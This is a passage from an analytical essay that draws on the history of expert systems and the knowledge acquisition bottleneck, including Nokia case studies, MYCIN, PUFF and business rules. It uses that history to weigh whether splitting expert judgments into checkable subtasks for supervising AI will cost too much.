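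These "managerial" reasons overlap with the bottleneck. Losing a developer ends a system's use only if nobody else can understand and change the rules. R1's maintainers needed a long course and an apprenticeship, and few companies could have paid for either. The catalogue also listed applications that had already been built and reported, so projects abandoned during interviews with the expert were unlikely to appear in it.

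A group at Nokia that built expert systems from 1986 onwards gave a closer look at a few cases. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight of them, including these five:

| System | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | A prototype was easy, but the engineers' design rules were hard to keep up to date. The graphical interface survived. |
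| CabCon | Designing cables | The rules couldn't produce enough variety, and users found the results clumsy to correct. Trial use ended in 1996. |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Users mostly arranged the tasks by hand. It continued as a visual planning tool. |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Staff configured several hundred deliveries with it, until that business shrank. |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | A bank used its few thousand rules, which were hard to verify and maintain. |

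Only DXCON fits Gill's explanation closely. The problems with RFT and CabCon came at least partly from their rules. Most of the knowledge in MATIAS was already in written loan policies and regulations, so its builders had little need to elicit tacit knowledge, but they still had trouble maintaining the system.

A change elsewhere can also make a good expert system pointless. Bobrow and his co-authors spent three months on a program to diagnose faults in a troublesome disk unit at Xerox. During a three-month pause in the project, Xerox replaced the unit with one that had a single circuit board, so technicians could just swap the board.

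Tom Gruber, who wrote his doctoral thesis on knowledge acquisition, describes a similar pattern across the industry. His web page *Knowledge Acquisition* says that companies chose relational databases, which are tables of facts, because tables are far easier to build and maintain, and that "easier wins over better". It still names the bottleneck as the main reason that expert systems did not spread. The two explanations are compatible, since databases were easier in large part because expert knowledge is hard to acquire.

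People also had reasons to resist expert systems. Vlaanderen noted that experts risked losing jobs or prestige once companies set out to replace them at least partly with programs, so companies could not expect them to cooperate enthusiastically. It is hard to tell an expert who withholds knowledge from one who can't put it into words. Gill later found, in *Expert Systems Usage* (1996), that long-term use depended on how a system changed its users' jobs. Specialists who write rubrics for AI developers may face a similar conflict if they expect the models to compete with them.

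Asking a strong model for a single judgment of the whole is simpler than splitting the judgment into subtasks. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one overall score did about as well as elaborate groups of criteria. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, requesting a whole table of data at once beat the staged workflow. If organisations again choose the easier method, they will drop decomposition even where it would catch more errors, unless they can see those errors and bear the consequences. This is a prediction about adoption, not about whether the subtasks would work.

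### Whether the bottleneck was overstated

Cullen and Bryman, who surveyed expert-system projects in 1988, argued that people had overstated the bottleneck. Other surveys from the period lend this some support. Nurminen and his co-authors summarise a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont. Most were very small and had a single developer, and the problem's difficulty did not help predict success. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that tiny teams with modest goals had produced most of the working applications in one of the more experienced groups they surveyed, while some famous names had yet to deliver any. They blamed a lack of management commitment, poor organisation and fear of the costs.

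But surveys of this kind mostly cover projects that someone thought worth starting. Bobrow and his co-authors advised builders to choose tasks that take an expert an hour or two, to avoid any that need much common sense, and to turn down longer tasks unless they consist of a short one repeated. Builders who followed this advice would rarely meet the bottleneck, because they had avoided tasks that depend on knowledge that is hard to extract. The surveys can therefore show that many useful tasks needed little extraction, but not that extraction was easy in general.

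The pioneers who met in 2018 disagreed about why expert systems declined. Edward Feigenbaum recalled that in 1987 he asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories what to tell Americans about Japan's experience, and the president answered, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Feigenbaum also blamed corporate computing departments, which were afraid to put anything unfamiliar on machines that the business depended on. Paul Harmon, who had written a newsletter about the industry, thought there had never been enough demand. Lenat and others at the meeting rejected that explanation.

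They agreed more readily that the methods had outlived the companies. Feigenbaum said that ordinary business software had absorbed rule-based systems. He recalled some Oracle employees at one of his tutorials who decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could build the technique into their own product. Harmon said that several of the old vendors had moved into "business rules", where a team writes a company's existing procedures as rules that software enforces. By his account, Wells Fargo had 300 people doing this.

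The pioneers had an obvious interest in saying that their work lives on, but business rules do exist. The knowledge that survived the move to business rules is very easy to capture, Harmon told the Computer History Museum, because it is already in a rulebook, so nobody has to interview an expert. The success of business rules is therefore weak evidence that the bottleneck was overstated for other kinds of knowledge. For subtasks, it suggests that checks based on written standards will become routine first, such as whether a moisture reading matches the instrument's log.

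### The argument from precedent

Someone who doubts that factored cognition will work can turn this history into an argument:

1. Expert systems and factored cognition both need people to split expertise into pieces that others can check separately.
2. The builders of expert systems could not get those pieces at a reasonable cost.
3. So people who split up judgments in order to supervise AI won't get them at a reasonable cost either.

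The argument doesn't depend on why the pieces were expensive, which makes it attractive but also weakens it. If they were expensive because engineers had to write tacit knowledge as rules, the conclusion doesn't follow for pieces that nobody has to write as rules.

### Pieces that keep the judgment inside

At the 2018 meeting, Denny Brown of the company Teknowledge described how people learn to sort newly hatched chicks by sex. The trainee guesses and an expert says "right" or "wrong" until the trainee can do it too, though neither of them can say what they are looking for.

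A knowledge engineer could get no rule out of this expert, but an expert's answers can be easy to check even when the knowledge behind them is impossible to state. "Is this chick female?" is an excellent subtask because it is small, it doesn't depend on the rest of the farm's work, and the farmer can check the answer by waiting for the bird to grow up.

The claim that both approaches need the same kind of piece is therefore only partly true. A rule has to contain the expert's reasoning in a form that a simple engine can apply, whereas a subtask can contain just the question and leave the reasoning to whoever answers it. The Dreyfus brothers' objection is much weaker against this kind of decomposition, provided that the person who answers sees enough of the situation.

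Someone still has to make the decomposition explicit by deciding that the chick's sex matters, what else to ask, and how to combine the answers. Experts at DEC readily listed the subtasks of configuring a computer, but MYCIN's plan stayed hidden in the order of the clauses until Clancey diagrammed it. The difficulty of getting experts to say what they know therefore shifts from the content of the subtasks to the choice of subtasks, and a missing subtask can do as much damage as a missing rule.

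### What language models change about the cost

The claim about cost is wrong as a general statement about the past. PUFF took less than 50 hours of an expert's time. Feigenbaum put the upkeep of DEC's configuration system at $2.7 million a year in 1987, against a reported saving of $25 million. Brown's company built a program to detect fraud or mismanagement at car dealerships that borrowed from General Motors' finance arm. Only two people at the lender could do this. Just before testing, one dealership went bankrupt and cost the lender $8 million. When the team ran the unfinished program on the dealership's old books, it found the problem in records from about a year before the collapse. This is Brown's account of his own company's work, but nothing in it is implausible.

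Expert systems became too expensive when they needed very broad knowledge, as Cyc did, or when the knowledge kept changing and the savings were too small to pay for revision. Language models reduce both expenses. They already have much of the background that Lenat's staff tried to write by hand, so a person asking about a damp wall doesn't have to explain what a wall is. They can also write and revise the subtasks. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes systems that split a goal into subtasks, write and run software, inspect the intermediate results, identify errors and change their plans, all of which knowledge engineers did by hand.

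Feigenbaum described part of the change as a move from gold bars to gold dust. When his group interviewed a doctor, they wanted a gold bar, with all the doctor's rules of good judgment packaged together. Modern machine learning instead collects gold dust, perhaps 100,000 labelled examples that each contain very little. His group worked from about 215 lung cases, but a physician had explained each one. A language model already trained on a vast amount of text can often do a task with a few hundred examples and no explanations, as GPT-4o did with the tutors' replies.

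Even when a model writes subtasks quickly, an expert can still need a long time to check them. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 subtasks for reviewing surveyors' reports in a few minutes. If a surveyor needs three minutes to decide whether each one is sensible, checking them all will take her 50 hours, about as long as the expert spent on PUFF. She will also have to notice what is missing from the list, which is harder. A second model can help with both, but if it learned from similar text, it may overlook the same things.

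Those omissions are most likely in the specialised knowledge that, as Buchanan observed, mostly isn't in print. King similarly says that human scientists still have better physical grounding and tacit experimental understanding than current AI. A model should therefore be good at drafting the subtasks that a textbook would suggest. The designer still needs the surveyor to point out details like the washing machine in the corner, and she is most likely to mention it when she sees a case where it matters.

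So the precedent is a reason to measure the work in hours of expert attention instead of the number of pieces written, but it doesn't establish that subtasks will require too much work.

### Checking the judgment inside a piece

A sceptic could fairly reply that leaving the judgment inside a subtask makes the subtask easy to write, but somebody then has to check the judgment, which is the problem decomposition was supposed to solve. The designer can keep splitting the subtask until a clerk can check it, but then someone has to state what the expert based the judgment on, and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck returns. If the designer stops earlier, only another expert can check the answer.

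A chick sexer's judgment can be checked when the chick grows up. Some other judgments can also be checked soon enough to be useful. If a surveyor blames a pipe, for example, a plumber can open the floor and look. But a physician's advice to wait a week can be sound even if the patient gets worse, and it may take years to learn whether an AI system's research plan was good.

When there is no outcome to check a judgment against, the usual substitute is a second opinion. But HealthBench's physicians often disagreed among themselves, as did MYCIN's raters, which makes it hard to tell a wrong answer from a contested one. Asking the expert for her reasons helps less than it seems to, because she may have come up with them afterwards. The Dreyfus brothers thought that experts deliberate when they have time, to improve an intuition, so a checker might at least ask the expert to take a second, slower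 look.

Even so, a subtask that requires judgment is easier to check than the whole task it came from. The insurer's 300-page report on damp might yield 2,000 subtasks, and a clerk or a program could settle 1,600 of them. A surveyor would need 100 hours to check the other 400 at 15 minutes each. She could check a random 40 of them in 10 hours, and if she found many errors, the insurer would know not to trust the report.

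The insurer would learn less from a sample with no errors. If 28 of the 400 answers were wrong, a sample of 40 would include none of them about one time in 20. A wrong answer about the leaking pipe would be enough on its own to make the repairs pointless.
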